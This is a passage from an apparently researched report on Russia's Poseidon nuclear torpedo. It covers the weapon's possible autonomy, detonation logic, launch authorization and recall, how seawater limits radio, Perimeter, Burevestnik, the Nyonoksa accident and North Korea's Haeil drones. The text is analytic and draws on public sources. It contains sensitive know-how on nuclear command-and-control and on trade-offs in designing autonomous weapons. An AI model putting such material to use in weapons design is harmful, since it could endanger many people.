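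Russian torpedoes have homed on ships for decades. The Soviet Type 65, which entered service in 1973, was meant to attack American carrier groups, and a newer Russian torpedo, Futlyar, can follow a ship's sound or wake. But submarines fire these torpedoes from tens of kilometres away, so the crew has usually identified the ship and chosen the small area the torpedo will search. A Poseidon that searched for a carrier over hundreds of kilometres would have to distinguish it from tankers and container ships, so its software would have a much larger part in choosing the target than the software in these torpedoes does.

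A mistake by such a weapon would also be much more dangerous. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a nuclear weapon able to select its own target could hit the wrong one, widening a war or even striking an uninvolved country. In 2019 they found no evidence that Poseidon could select its own target. The ministry's statement and video are evidence that Russia wants others to believe Poseidon can attack carriers, but neither shows how it would find them.

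### Waiting

Boltenkov's idea of a Poseidon that lies motionless in the ocean until it receives a signal would not require the vehicle to exercise judgement. Its software would only have to keep listening and start the vehicle when it received the right code. It would be making a decision only if it worked out for itself when to start, for example by detecting nuclear explosions with its sensors. No official or analyst cited here has reported such a function, which would resemble Perimeter's sensors but be housed in the weapon instead of a bunker.

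The engineering may be a bigger obstacle than the software. The drawing on the 2015 slide suggests that Poseidon has no buoyancy system, according to Covert Shores. Without one, it probably could not hover and would have to keep moving or lie on the bottom. Most of the ocean floor is far deeper than 1,000 metres, so Poseidon could rest only on continental shelves, slopes and underwater mountains. Sutton adds that it seems to lack the small thrusters a drone would need for slow manoeuvres. This is better evidence than Boltenkov's remark, although the drawing is old and a seabed container like the reported Skif would make buoyancy less important.

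Sutton's other argument is less convincing. He reasons that if Poseidon were a drone with unlimited range, Russia could launch it from a pier and would not need an enormous submarine to carry it. But an enemy could destroy the pier in a first strike, and a submarine at sea is harder to find, so Russia would have reason to use submarines whether Poseidon was a drone or a torpedo.

A long wait would also be hard on the reactor. Furgolle thinks it was probably designed for short bursts rather than long operation, but he cites Sutton for this, so his opinion isn't independent. Hruby reports speculation that the reactor uses a lead-bismuth coolant, which solidifies at about 125°C. Soviet Alfa-class submarines used the same kind of coolant, and their crews had to keep the reactors hot even in port. A Poseidon with this coolant would have to keep it heated for months on a cold seabed, or melt it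 again before moving. According to other reports, the reactor is cooled by gas, which would avoid this problem.

### Detonation

In the simplest design, the warhead would explode when the navigation system calculated that Poseidon had reached the stored coordinates. A timer or contact with the seabed could serve as a backup. Nuclear warheads on missiles commonly have devices that prevent them from arming until they sense the acceleration of a real flight. Poseidon's warhead could similarly require hours of high pressure and a long distance travelled before arming, which would make an explosion near its own submarine less likely.

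Such rules are harder to write for a vehicle that is lost or damaged. It might disarm itself and sink, carry on towards its best estimate of the target, or explode where it was. If it carried on with an error as large as the 211 kilometres in the table, it could explode off a different city, and if it went badly off course across the North Atlantic, it could end up near Canada instead of the United States. Designers could also set the warhead to explode if an enemy attacked the vehicle, which would make it dangerous to intercept near a coast. Russia has not published its choices, which people would have made without knowing the circumstances in which the software would apply them.

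### What is new compared with a missile?

An intercontinental missile also steers itself after launch, but only for a small part of its flight. Its main engines burn for about three to five minutes. An upper stage may then adjust its course while releasing the warheads, which mostly fall without further steering. Inertial errors therefore have little time to grow. One American submarine-launched missile of the 1970s, using inertial guidance alone, could land half its warheads within about 560 metres of the aim point. Poseidon would have to steer throughout its journey, and a 57-hour crossing is about 85 times as long as a missile's 40-minute flight.

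The longer journey also leaves more time for something to break. Suppose the chance of a disabling fault were 1% per hour. A missile would have a better than 99% chance of completing a 40-minute flight, but Poseidon would have only a 56% chance of completing a 57-hour crossing. At 20 knots, the chance would fall to about 13%. The 1% is only an illustration, but it helps explain why an engineer would prefer simple software and few moving parts.

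Space is also a more predictable environment than the sea. A warhead above the atmosphere moves under gravity, which engineers can calculate very accurately, while Poseidon would meet currents and an imperfectly mapped seabed. Opponents would also have days to find it, compared with the minutes available to missile defences. Poseidon's designers therefore have more reason than missile designers to give their weapon some ability to react, and the weapon would have more opportunity to use it.

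Other machines have already performed most of the individual functions:

| Function | Earlier example | What would be different in Poseidon |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Torpedoes | Starting a reactor at sea |
| Reactor control | Soviet radar satellites | Much more power, and possibly different rules for faults |
| Navigation to a port | Missiles and underwater drones | Days of steering with few chances to correct errors |
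| Obstacle avoidance | Underwater drones | Much higher speed |
| Evasion by fixed rules | Ordinary automatic controls | Reacting to pursuers for days |
| Evasion by judging an enemy's behaviour | Partly, in modern torpedoes | New for a nuclear weapon on an ocean crossing |
| Search for a moving carrier | Homing torpedoes, over small areas | Choosing a nuclear target over a very large area |
| Waiting for a signal | Remotely controlled sea mines | A reactor and a nuclear warhead |
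| Deciding when to start an attack | Captor, an American sea mine | New for a nuclear weapon |
| Detonation at set coordinates | Automatic fuzes | Greater risk that the calculated position is wrong |

Autonomous attack is older than modern AI. The Captor mine, which entered service in 1979, waited in deep water, distinguished the sound of a submarine from that of a surface ship, and released a torpedo without human approval. Navies accepted this in a conventional weapon that could sink only one vessel by mistake.

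To attack a port, Poseidon needs only old kinds of automation, but they must keep working for much longer than they do in a missile. Its autonomy would be new if the software chose how to evade pursuers, picked an aircraft carrier out of ocean traffic or decided when to attack. The only evidence that it could choose how to evade pursuers is a Russian article from 2016. The evidence that it could pick out a carrier is a statement and a video that don't explain the method, and there is no evidence that it could decide when to attack.

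## Who controls it after launch, and could it be called back?

Russia's leaders would decide whether to use Poseidon, and a submarine crew would release it. Reversing the decision after that would depend on whether a message can reach a torpedo as much as a kilometre under water, and on how its designers programmed it to behave when no message comes.

### The order to launch

The Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a Cheget, the portable terminal that journalists call the "nuclear briefcase". The terminals are part of Kazbek, the computerised system that controls Russia's nuclear forces, and send codes permitting the use of nuclear weapons. Permission takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two terminals, according to Ryabikhin's 2019 report for the Nautilus Institute, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

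*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's 2001 reference book on Russian nuclear forces, describes two stages in ordering a nuclear launch. First, the president, as supreme commander, issues a "preliminary command" that connects the lines of the command system. Without it, the system probably cannot carry a launch order. The president then chooses a type of strike, and the General Staff's central command post sends the launch order with one code that proves it is genuine and others that unlock the weapons. Relay stations pass the order to submarines and bombers.

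Soviet designers added a safeguard that let the supreme commander issue a launch order only after the early-warning system had reported a missile attack. To strike first, officers at the central command post would have had to create that report by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister. This allowed the military leadership to stop one person from starting a nuclear war.

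In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. The general on duty passed the alert to the highest levels and the Kazbek system was activated, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

Public accounts give few details and do not fully agree. According to a note to the chapter in Podvig's book, there is almost no information about the command system, and the description relies on a few unclassified reports. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities*, an American analysis, gives a different sequence, in which the president sends a code and the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the services each add digits in turn before the message reaches the units. In this version, which rests partly on a newspaper article from 26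 December 1991, the day the Soviet Union ceased to exist, the process takes 15 to 20 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that two terminals are enough, or with a surprise attack that leaves only a few minutes to respond. In all the accounts, though, more than one person takes part and the codes come from the top.

Russia held its annual nuclear exercise on 22 October 2025, with Putin taking part by video link. General Gerasimov told him it was meant to practise "the procedure for authorizing and deploying nuclear weapons", according to The Moscow Times (2025). A Yars missile flew from Plesetsk in northern Russia to a test range in Kamchatka, the submarine *Bryansk* fired a missile from the Barents Sea, and bombers launched cruise missiles. The exercise is good evidence that an order can reach a missile submarine in peacetime, when everyone is expecting it. Russia announced no role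 for Poseidon in the exercise, although it tested the weapon six days later.

### From the General Staff to the torpedo

Russia has not published a launch procedure for Poseidon. A carrier submarine's crew would plausibly receive orders much as a missile submarine's crew does, with a preliminary command, a code to authenticate the order, and codes to unlock the weapon. Russia already has the transmitters and relay stations for this and has no obvious reason to build a separate network for two to four more submarines.

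Some parts of the procedure would not transfer so easily. *Belgorod* is thought to serve the Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, which Lemmer says is separate from the navy and answers directly to the defence ministry. An order to *Belgorod* might therefore bypass the naval commanders who would relay one to *Bryansk*. *Khabarovsk*, which is due to join the Pacific Fleet, may fit the ordinary chain of command better.

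A ballistic missile's unlocking codes arrive before launch. Russia could likewise send Poseidon's codes before the crew releases it, or wait and send them while the torpedo is on its way. Waiting would make a Poseidon that escaped or malfunctioned much less likely to cause a nuclear explosion, but a torpedo that never received the codes would be useless.

The early-warning rule would also be a problem if Russia wanted to launch Poseidon during a crisis, before any attack, and have it wait for a second order. Officers would have to either fake a report of a missile attack, as they would for a first strike, or follow a special procedure for launching a nuclear weapon without yet authorizing its use. If Russia has written such a procedure, it has kept it secret.

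### Why seawater blocks radio

Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave passing through it drives small currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. The distance over which the wave falls to about 37% of its original strength is the skin depth:

δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, practically the same as in empty space), and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for seawater. Engineers can choose only the frequency. Because it is under the square root, reaching ten times deeper requires a frequency a hundred times lower.

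The formula gives a skin depth of 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz, a typical frequency for naval broadcasts to submarines, and 28 metres at 82 hertz, the frequency of Russia's ZEVS transmitter on the Kola Peninsula. The signal loses about 8.7 decibels with each skin depth it travels, and a loss of 10 decibels is a tenfold drop in power.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss over 10 m | Loss over 100 m | Loss over 1,000 m |
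|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kHz | 1.8 m | 49 dB | 488 dB | about 4,900 dB |
| 82 Hz | 28 m | 3 dB | 31 dB | 313 dB |

A sensitive receiver can cope with a loss of 31 decibels, which leaves less than a thousandth of the signal's power, but a loss of 313 decibels divides the power by a 32-digit number, and no larger transmitter could make up for that. To lose only 31 decibels over 1,000 metres, a signal would need a frequency of about 0.8 hertz. Poseidon would therefore be out of radio reach at its full diving depth, and would have to come up or send up an antenna to receive a signal.

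### Ways of getting a message through

Very low frequencies reach deepest but carry very little information. The United States used to run a transmitter at 76 hertz that needed about 15 minutes to send three letters. At that rate, a twelve-letter code, long enough to be very hard to guess, would take an hour to send, and a Poseidon at 70 knots would travel 70 nautical miles in that time. Russia's transmitter may be faster, but its frequency sets a similar limit. A Poseidon also could not confirm an order it received this way. Furgolle notes that antennas for such frequencies are kilometres long or longer. A submarine can trail a wire that is good enough for listening, but not for transmitting.

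American missile submarines can stay deep and send up an antenna instead. Each Ohio-class submarine has two buoys that it can tow at a much shallower depth, used only to receive messages for the nuclear force, according to TWZ's *This Buoy Helps Ballistic Missile Submarines Get Nuclear Strike Orders*. Furgolle considers buoys, masts and towed antennas poorly suited to small drones. Poseidon is larger, so size is less of a problem, but its speed makes towing harder. At a depth of 1,000 metres it would need more than a kilometre of cable, which would create enormous drag at 70 knots. Michael Petersen expects Poseidon to make a slow crossing, partly to keep such links open.

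Sound travels much further under water than radio does. In 1991 oceanographers lowered loudspeakers into the sea near Heard Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, and colleagues picked up the signals off both coasts of the United States. A loud, low-pitched code could therefore reach a torpedo at any depth. The signal would take more than 80 minutes to cover the distance from the Barents Sea to New York, and Poseidon's own noise would probably drown it out when the torpedo is moving fast. Foreign navies would also hear the code, and could record it and play it back later.

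| Link | Where the receiver must be | Could Poseidon reply? | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio at 82 Hz | Within the top one or two hundred metres | No | Little, but Poseidon must trail a long wire and probably slow down |
| Radio at 20 kHz | Within the top 10 to 20 metres | No | A vehicle or antenna close to the surface |
| Towed buoy | Antenna near the surface, vehicle deeper | Only if the buoy surfaces and transmits | The buoy's wake, or its radio signal |
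| Sound | Any depth, if the vehicle is quiet enough | Yes | The sender's position, and Poseidon's if it replies |
| Satellite | At the surface | Yes | The vehicle or its mast, to radar and aircraft |

Surfacing gives Poseidon the best connection but removes most of its protection. Underwater drones in general become easier to detect when they surface to transmit, according to an article for the Naval Submarine League, an American association. A compromise would be to stay deep and rise to listen at set times. If Poseidon did so every six hours, it would travel up to 420 nautical miles between checks at top speed, and an order to stop could take up to six hours to reach it.

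### A torpedo without a link

Poseidon's designers could avoid all these difficulties by giving it no receiver. Nobody could then jam the torpedo or send it false instructions, but an order to launch would also be an order to strike, because Russia could not call it back. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an enemy could still hack such a weapon by planting harmful software during maintenance, before it leaves port.

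Russia could not stop Poseidon after launch. If Russia and the United States agreed to a ceasefire ten hours after a launch from the Barents Sea, the torpedo would have another 47 hours to run at top speed. Moscow could do little except trust Washington with the route of a weapon designed to be impossible to intercept, and hope that the US Navy could destroy it in time.

Ballistic missiles can't be recalled after launch either, and governments have chosen to accept that. Test missiles carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them in flight, but neither the United States nor Russia is known to put one on deployed missiles. An enemy who obtained the code could use it to defeat the whole force. The case for a recall order is much stronger for a weapon that travels for several days, because there is far more time to reconsider, but the risk of a stolen code is just as serious.

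### A torpedo that can listen

With a receiver, Poseidon could continue towards its target unless it received an order to stop. The government would keep some chance to change its mind, and the weapon would still work if an attack destroyed every transmitter in Russia. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a recall function can fail, that the difficulty of underwater radio makes failure more likely, and that hackers could use the receiver to break into the system. A third party might take control of such a weapon to try to start a war between two others.

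A one-way link also has a political weakness. Since Poseidon could not answer, Moscow would not know whether a recall had worked and could not honestly assure Washington that it had. If a submarine had released six Poseidons and each had an independent 90% chance of receiving the order, there would be a 47% chance that at least one kept going. The 90% is invented, but the problem is general because a recall has to reach every weapon, even though retaliation can succeed if only one gets through.

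The designers could instead make Poseidon wait near its target for a final order. During the Cold War the United States used a similar rule for its bombers, whose crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. Waiting would give leaders days to think, but Poseidon would then need a working communication link, and the designers would have to decide beforehand what it should do if no order arrives.

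If Poseidon is programmed to abort when it receives no signal, a broken antenna would mean the loss of one torpedo. But an attack on Russia would probably destroy the transmitters, and Poseidon is supposed to work after such an attack. ZEVS is a fixed installation at a known location, with antenna lines tens of kilometres long. If Poseidon is instead programmed to attack when it receives no signal, it could still retaliate after the leadership was dead, but a broken antenna could cause it to destroy a city after the war had ended or before it had begun. Crewed submarines can lose contact too, but their officers can try other radio channels, listen to civilian broadcasts and discuss what to do.

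A recall order would also have to include instructions for what the vehicle does next. Poseidon could disarm its warhead and sink, leaving a reactor and nuclear material on the seabed, or it could travel to a meeting point where a ship would have to recover a highly radioactive object. Aerial drones often have instructions to fly home if they lose contact, but these don't guarantee their return. Horowitz and colleagues note that an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011 and the Iranians obtained its technology.

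For a weapon of last resort aimed at ports, the most plausible designs are a torpedo with no communication link after launch and one that continues to its target unless recalled. A torpedo that waits for a final order would suit this purpose least, because retaliation would depend on transmitters that might no longer exist. This is a guess about what engineers would prefer, since no public evidence shows which receivers, if any, Poseidon has.

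### What Russians have claimed

The most direct Russian remark about recall comes from Alexei Leonkov, a military commentator. In August 2026 Lenta.ru quoted him as saying that nobody could reach or catch Poseidon, and that cancelling its strike was also impossible. His words suggest that Poseidon has no recall function, but he may have meant only that an enemy could not avert the strike. He was explaining why foreigners fear the weapon and have nothing to use against it. He holds no official position in the programme and gave no technical explanation.

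Dmitry Boltenkov describes a Poseidon that lies still until a signal activates it, which would require a receiver. Leonkov's remark, taken literally, suggests a weapon with no working link after launch. Both could be true if Poseidon stopped receiving signals once it had begun its attack, but more likely the two commentators were imagining different weapons. The Jamestown Foundation also writes that Poseidon can patrol covertly for long periods, but gives no evidence.

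After the October 2025 test, Putin said nothing about communicating with Poseidon, which is unsurprising because officials have good reason not to discuss recall. If they said that Russia could recall the torpedo, foreign intelligence services would look for the recall code. Denying it would mean admitting that Russia might be unable to keep a promise to stop fighting.

### Skif

Skif, the reported seabed version, would also remove the submarine crew. Lemmer treats it as a rumour. The main support for it is H. I. Sutton's interpretation of a Russian video and of the equipment on *Akademik Aleksandrov*, a special-purpose ship that entered service in 2020. The military attraction is that an enemy can track and sink a carrier submarine before it fires, but would have to search a large area of seabed to find a container.

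For weeks or months, nobody would be near a Skif to check an order, notice a leak or refuse to act. An attack would start when a receiver and its software accepted a signal. Russia would have given up physical possession of a nuclear weapon before deciding to use it. Foreign divers or underwater vehicles could find the container, tamper with it or carry it off, and Moscow might not know. A 1971 treaty restricts nuclear weapons on the seabed.

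In some places, communicating with a weapon waiting on the seabed would be easier than with a moving Poseidon. At the average depth of the Barents Sea, about 230 metres, a signal at 82 hertz would lose some 72 decibels, which is severe but far less than 313. A floating antenna would reduce the loss further. A cable to the shore would be better still, because it would carry messages both ways and let officers check the weapon's condition every day. But an enemy could follow the cable to the container or cut it. The designers would again have to decide whether the weapon should abort or attack if it lost contact, even though it might have been waiting since before the crisis began.

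Russia could reduce these dangers by keeping Skifs in port and laying them only in an emergency. Lemmer notes that Russia would need special surface ships to retrieve them from the seabed, and such ships are much easier to follow than submarines. Laying Skifs in a crisis would probably reveal at least their general location, which would defeat much of the purpose. They would be better hidden if Russia laid them early, but that would leave nuclear weapons unattended in peacetime.

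### Perimeter

Perimeter began as a way to get launch orders through after an attack had cut the ordinary lines. Its main components are command rockets, which broadcast the launch order and the codes from the air for 20 to 50 minutes over the areas where Russia keeps its missiles. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, missiles in silos could then launch without action by their local crews, and submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal directly or through relay stations.

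The dispute is about who launches the command rockets. In the original plan, the supreme commander would switch Perimeter on after early signs of an attack, and the rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a certain time. The chapter reports that the Soviet Union rejected this plan and apparently never deployed the automatic version, because officials feared they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun. Instead, people in a command centre launch the rockets. To do so without a direct order, they need the supreme commander's permission in advance, and the two conditions that former officers described must also be met, which are that the link is lost and explosions are detected.

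RAND, an American research organisation, makes Perimeter sound more independent, describing it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. This does not contradict the chapter, because duty officers in a bunker are not national leaders. Former Soviet officials disagree more seriously. Some cited by Horowitz and colleagues said that the Soviet Union never put a "dead hand" into service, though they may have meant only a fully automatic one. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic.

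Russian officials have confirmed little about Perimeter beyond its existence. Ryabikhin reports that it entered service in 1986, according to the defence ministry's website, and that the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on combat duty. He also cites unconfirmed information that its central component uses artificial intelligence. In a 1980s system, this would most likely mean fixed rules that compare sensor readings. Russia may have modernised it since, but an unconfirmed report is poor evidence that a machine now decides whether to retaliate. The evidence best supports the reading that people launch the command rockets and that much of what follows is automatic.

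There is no good evidence that Perimeter and Poseidon form a single doomsday machine, as popular accounts sometimes claim. Ryabikhin, writing a year after Putin presented Poseidon, names only land-based and submarine-launched missiles as receiving Perimeter's orders, though this proves little by itself because Poseidon was still years from service. A submarine carrying Poseidon could well receive a launch order through Perimeter, as other submarines probably can, but its crew would still have to release the torpedo.

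Connecting directly to a Poseidon already at sea would be much harder. The command rockets broadcast for less than an hour, and their signal could not reach a vehicle at its full depth. If Poseidon rose to listen briefly every six hours, it would have only a 6% to 14% chance of catching a broadcast of 20 to 50 minutes. Relay stations could repeat the message if they survived. Skif would be better suited to a direct connection because it could keep an antenna up all the time. However, nobody has shown that Russia has built either Skif or such a link.

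### Would Russian commanders let it go?

In a 2015 commentary for Brookings, Steven Pifer doubted that Russian commanders would want an unmanned nuclear weapon roaming the ocean or waiting near its target. The history of Perimeter supports his doubt. Soviet leaders had a strong motive to automate retaliation and a working design for it, but they rejected the design because they might not be able to stop the system. The rule that a first strike requires the defence minister as well as the president reflects the same caution.

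The reply is that the crew of a carrier submarine keeps custody of Poseidon until it receives a valid order, so commanders would release the weapon only after the country's leaders had decided to use it, as with any missile. Soviet leaders accepted thousands of missiles that nobody could recall after launch, though they refused to let a machine begin a nuclear strike without a human order. This largely answers Pifer for a Poseidon that heads straight for a port. It does not answer him for a Poseidon that waits at sea, and still less for a Skif, because people give up control of those weapons before anyone has decided to strike.

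Crews are not a perfect safeguard either. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet submarine *B-59* carried a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. Accounts differ, but in some of them the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and other officers talked him out of it. Codes from the General Staff would make an unauthorised launch much harder today, if Russia uses them for Poseidon.

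Even if the order is valid, the reply holds only if days alone at sea are equivalent to a missile's short flight. Russia could shorten the torpedo's time alone by releasing it closer to its target. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that a Poseidon released near Bermuda would reach New York in about ten and a half hours. But the submarine would first have to cross much of the Atlantic, whereas Hruby describes Poseidon as a weapon for release in safe waters. Releasing it there would keep the crew further from danger, but the warhead would travel for longer with nobody in charge of it.

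## Which other nuclear delivery systems run without a crew?

Every nuclear missile flies without a crew, usually for less than an hour, but Poseidon would travel for days. Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Haeil, a series of North Korean underwater drones, come close to that endurance. Nobody is known to have built an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and the air force best placed to build one has chosen to keep a crew aboard.

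### Burevestnik

A cruise missile flies through the air like a small aircraft instead of arcing through space. An ordinary one burns jet fuel and can fly a few thousand kilometres at most. Burevestnik would use a small reactor to heat the air passing through its engine, and the hot air leaving the back would push the missile forward. Hruby gives it a planned range of about 23,000 kilometres, more than halfway round the Earth, at less than the speed of sound. It could therefore fly low and take a long detour around radars and interceptors.

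The United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile from 1957 to 1964 and tested its engine on the ground in Nevada. It cancelled the project before any flight, partly because the engine would have scattered radioactive debris along the missile's route. Hruby notes that engineers have since made progress with closed-loop reactors, in which the coolant stays inside a sealed circuit. Such a reactor could heat the air without touching it, but it could still crack in flight or in a crash.

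American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests of the Burevestnik cruise missile by 2019 and considered only two partly successful, according to *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) by The Insider, an exiled Russian news outlet. In 2019, Hruby judged the missile the least mature of Russia's new nuclear weapons and thought deployment was at least a decade away, if it ever came. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, but many Western experts remained sceptical, according to C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023).

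Russia's most detailed claim concerns a flight on 21 October 2025. Five days later, General Gerasimov told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. He added that this was not its limit and that it could hit well-protected targets with "guaranteed accuracy" at any distance, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia announces successful test of Burevestnik intercontinental nuclear missile* (2025). Its average speed would have been about 933 kilometres an hour, similar to an airliner's, which fits the design Hruby described. The head of Norway's military intelligence service confirmed a launch from Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test archipelago, but not the distance or duration. Russia's defence ministry released no footage of the flight.

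Russia has not shown that it has deployed Burevestnik. According to Liang and Karamitsu, Putin said after the flight that the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile and build the infrastructure for it. In September 2024, the imagery analyst Decker Eveleth identified a possible launch site beside a nuclear warhead store near Vologda, north of Moscow. According to The Kyiv Independent's *From Poseidon to Kinzhal*, Putin announced at the November 2025 award ceremony that Burevestnik and Poseidon were ready for deployment, but the words it quotes, "All our plans are being fulfilled," are a much weaker claim.

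In August 2026 Russia was preparing to test the missile again. Satellite images showed two Il-976 aircraft at Rogachevo, the only airport on Novaya Zemlya. These aircraft track missiles, record their data and carry radiation detectors, Nilsen reports. The Burevestnik test complex at Pankovo is about 170 kilometres north of the airport. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that chartered ships had sailed to positions on both sides of the archipelago's northern island and turned back, which he took for a rehearsal. By early December, no launch or deployment had been reported. The missile is probably still in development, because it has made only one claimed long flight, has no announced role and faces a new round of trials, although armed forces also test weapons that are already in service.

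Russian commentators present Burevestnik as an answer to Golden Dome. Igor Korotchenko, who edits a Russian defence magazine, told Vesti in August 2026 that the American shield would rely mainly on interceptors in orbit, so Russia was testing a low-flying missile that is hard to notice. However, Trump's order also covers cruise missiles, and Burevestnik is exposed to detection and interception in a way that Poseidon mostly is not. Pavel Podvig told The Kyiv Independent that defenders would have time to detect a subsonic missile that flies for 10 or 15 hours and could intercept it by ordinary means. He thinks it has little military use and that this may be why no other country has built one.

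### Guidance and recall in a long flight

Vologda is roughly 7,700 kilometres from Washington by the shortest route, so Burevestnik would need just over eight hours at the claimed speed. A detour through the southern hemisphere could take twice as long. In 15 hours, an inertial system that drifts by two nautical miles an hour, the limit for airliners, would put the missile 56 kilometres off course. Even with a system as good as a submarine's, which drifts by a mile a day, the missile would miss by more than a kilometre. That might be close enough to hit a city with a nuclear warhead but not to destroy a buried command post, so Gerasimov's claim about protected targets depends on the missile's course being corrected during the flight.

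Correcting course is much easier in the air than under water. Burevestnik could receive satellite signals throughout its flight, and over land it could compare the height of the ground with a stored map. American and Soviet cruise missiles did this in the 1980s on flights of about three hours. The hardest part would be an approach over thousands of kilometres of open water, because the ocean has no landmarks and an enemy could jam the satellite signals. None of these methods requires the software to make decisions. According to the official transcript that Liang and Karamitsu quote, the missile performed "all prescribed vertical and horizontal maneuvers". If the manoeuvres were prescribed, engineers chose them before the flight, and the test is no evidence that Burevestnik can decide for itself how to avoid a defender.

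Radio can reach a missile in flight, so Burevestnik would be far easier to recall than a torpedo a kilometre underwater. Since 2004 the US Navy has had a conventional Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers can redirect to a different target by satellite. No public evidence shows that Burevestnik has such a link. Its designers would face the same choice about a recall order as Poseidon's designers, and would also have to decide where a missile with a hot reactor should come down.

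In 1961 the United States briefly deployed the Snark, an uncrewed, jet-powered cruise missile with a nuclear warhead. It could fly about 10,000 kilometres in roughly ten hours, using the stars to correct its course. In an earlier test, in December 1956, a Snark left its planned route over the Atlantic, did not respond to commands to turn back or destroy itself, and disappeared over Brazil. A farmer found the wreckage in the early 1980s.

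### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion on an offshore platform near Nyonoksa, a missile test range on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. According to The Insider, two more people, reportedly military personnel, died later, probably from acute radiation sickness. Later accounts put the death toll at five or seven, depending on whether they include these two. Several others received large doses of radiation.

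The defence ministry first said that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded and that no harmful substances had escaped. Russia's weather service then reported that gamma radiation in Severodvinsk, a city of nearly 200,000 people about 30 kilometres away, had briefly risen to between 4 and 16 times its normal level. The highest reading was 1.78 microsieverts an hour. Two hours at that level would give a person less than four microsieverts, far below the dose from one transatlantic flight. The danger was to people at the site and to the medical staff who treated them without knowing what had contaminated them.

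Rosatom said its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for the engine, a kind of battery that runs on the heat of naturally decaying material, with no chain reaction. But the weather service's samples contained strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140, which form when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Half of any barium-139 decays within about 83 minutes, so a chain reaction must have been running very shortly before the release, which a reactor explains far better than a battery does.

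The samples cannot identify the weapon, because both Burevestnik and Poseidon have reactors. Hruby, writing a few months later, considered it likely that the accident involved one of Russia's new delivery systems but called the reporting "quite speculative". Liang and Karamitsu state flatly that a Burevestnik prototype exploded. Their version matches the American government's. In October 2019 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile that had lain on the bed of the White Sea since a failed test the year before. The United States published no data to support this, but the account explains why nuclear engineers were on a platform at sea. The weapon was most likely Burevestnik, though Russia has never confirmed it.

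Later flight tests have left no comparable trace. Iversen knows of no case in which Norwegian or other international monitoring networks detected radiation after a launch from Novaya Zemlya. He warns that the missile may still release radiation in flight, since the wind may have carried any traces away from the detectors. If DiNanno's account is right, the deaths at Nyonoksa resulted from handling a lost vehicle, and Russia would have to do the same work if a Poseidon sank during a test or after a recall.

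### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea announced its *Haeil* drone (the name is Korean for "tsunami") in March 2023, saying that it had begun the project in 2012 and had carried out more than 50 trials since 2021. The state news agency, KCNA, said the drone would destroy naval groups and ports by raising a radioactive wave. Russian television makes the same claim about Poseidon, and the same objections apply. KCNA also said the drone could set out from any coast or port, or a surface ship could tow it out to sea.

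KCNA's reports of the tests give unusually exact times:

| Test | Claimed duration | Claimed distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haeil, 21–23 March 2023 | 59 hours 12 minutes | Not given | Unknown |
| Haeil-1, 25–27 March 2023 | 41 hours 27 minutes | 600 km | 14.5 km/h (7.8 knots) |
| Haeil-2, 4–7 April 2023 | 71 hours 6 minutes | 1,000 km | 14.1 km/h (7.6 knots) |
| Haeil-5-23, announced 19 January 2024 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

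The speeds are believable if the vehicles run on batteries, as outside analysts assume. Doubling the speed would cut the range to about a quarter. Even at eight knots, Haeil-1 could travel from Wonsan, on North Korea's east coast, to the South Korean port of Busan in about a day and a half, a trip within its claimed range. The American naval base at Sasebo in western Japan is within Haeil-2's claimed range.

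KCNA said the drones simulated these distances by following ovals, zigzags and figures of eight off North Korea's own coast. On such a course, a drone can stay near support ships that track its position, and navigation errors matter much less than they would on a straight run to Busan. The tests could therefore show, at best, that the batteries and motor last for three days. South Korea's military doubted even that, saying in March 2023 that the North's underwater drone was at an early stage of development and that the claims were probably exaggerated or fabricated. Nobody outside North Korea has published measurements that would confirm or refute the claims.

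KCNA did not explain how operators would communicate with Haeil while it was under way. It reported a depth of 80 to 150 metres for the first test. That is shallow compared with Poseidon's limit, but a 20-kilohertz naval radio signal would lose about 390 decibels by 80 metres, far too much for any receiver. North Korea is not known to have a transmitter like Russia's ZEVS, so the drone would have to rise or float an antenna to receive a recall order. The simplest design, a vehicle that follows a stored route to a port and explodes there, would need no link.

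North Korea has more recently tested other weapons. In October 2026 it tested a torpedo called Zam-2.0, which state media described as equipped with artificial intelligence, according to Sokolin's *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo* (2026). State media released no pictures and called it a precision-guided torpedo, not a nuclear drone. On 9 November North Korea tested a high-speed torpedo that it plans to give its navy in early 2027, but disclosed no specifications, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026). If the October claim is true, AI might help a torpedo recognise a ship at short range. The claim would still provide little information about Haeil, whose reported tests involved only following a course.

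### Does a weak navy have more reason to build one?

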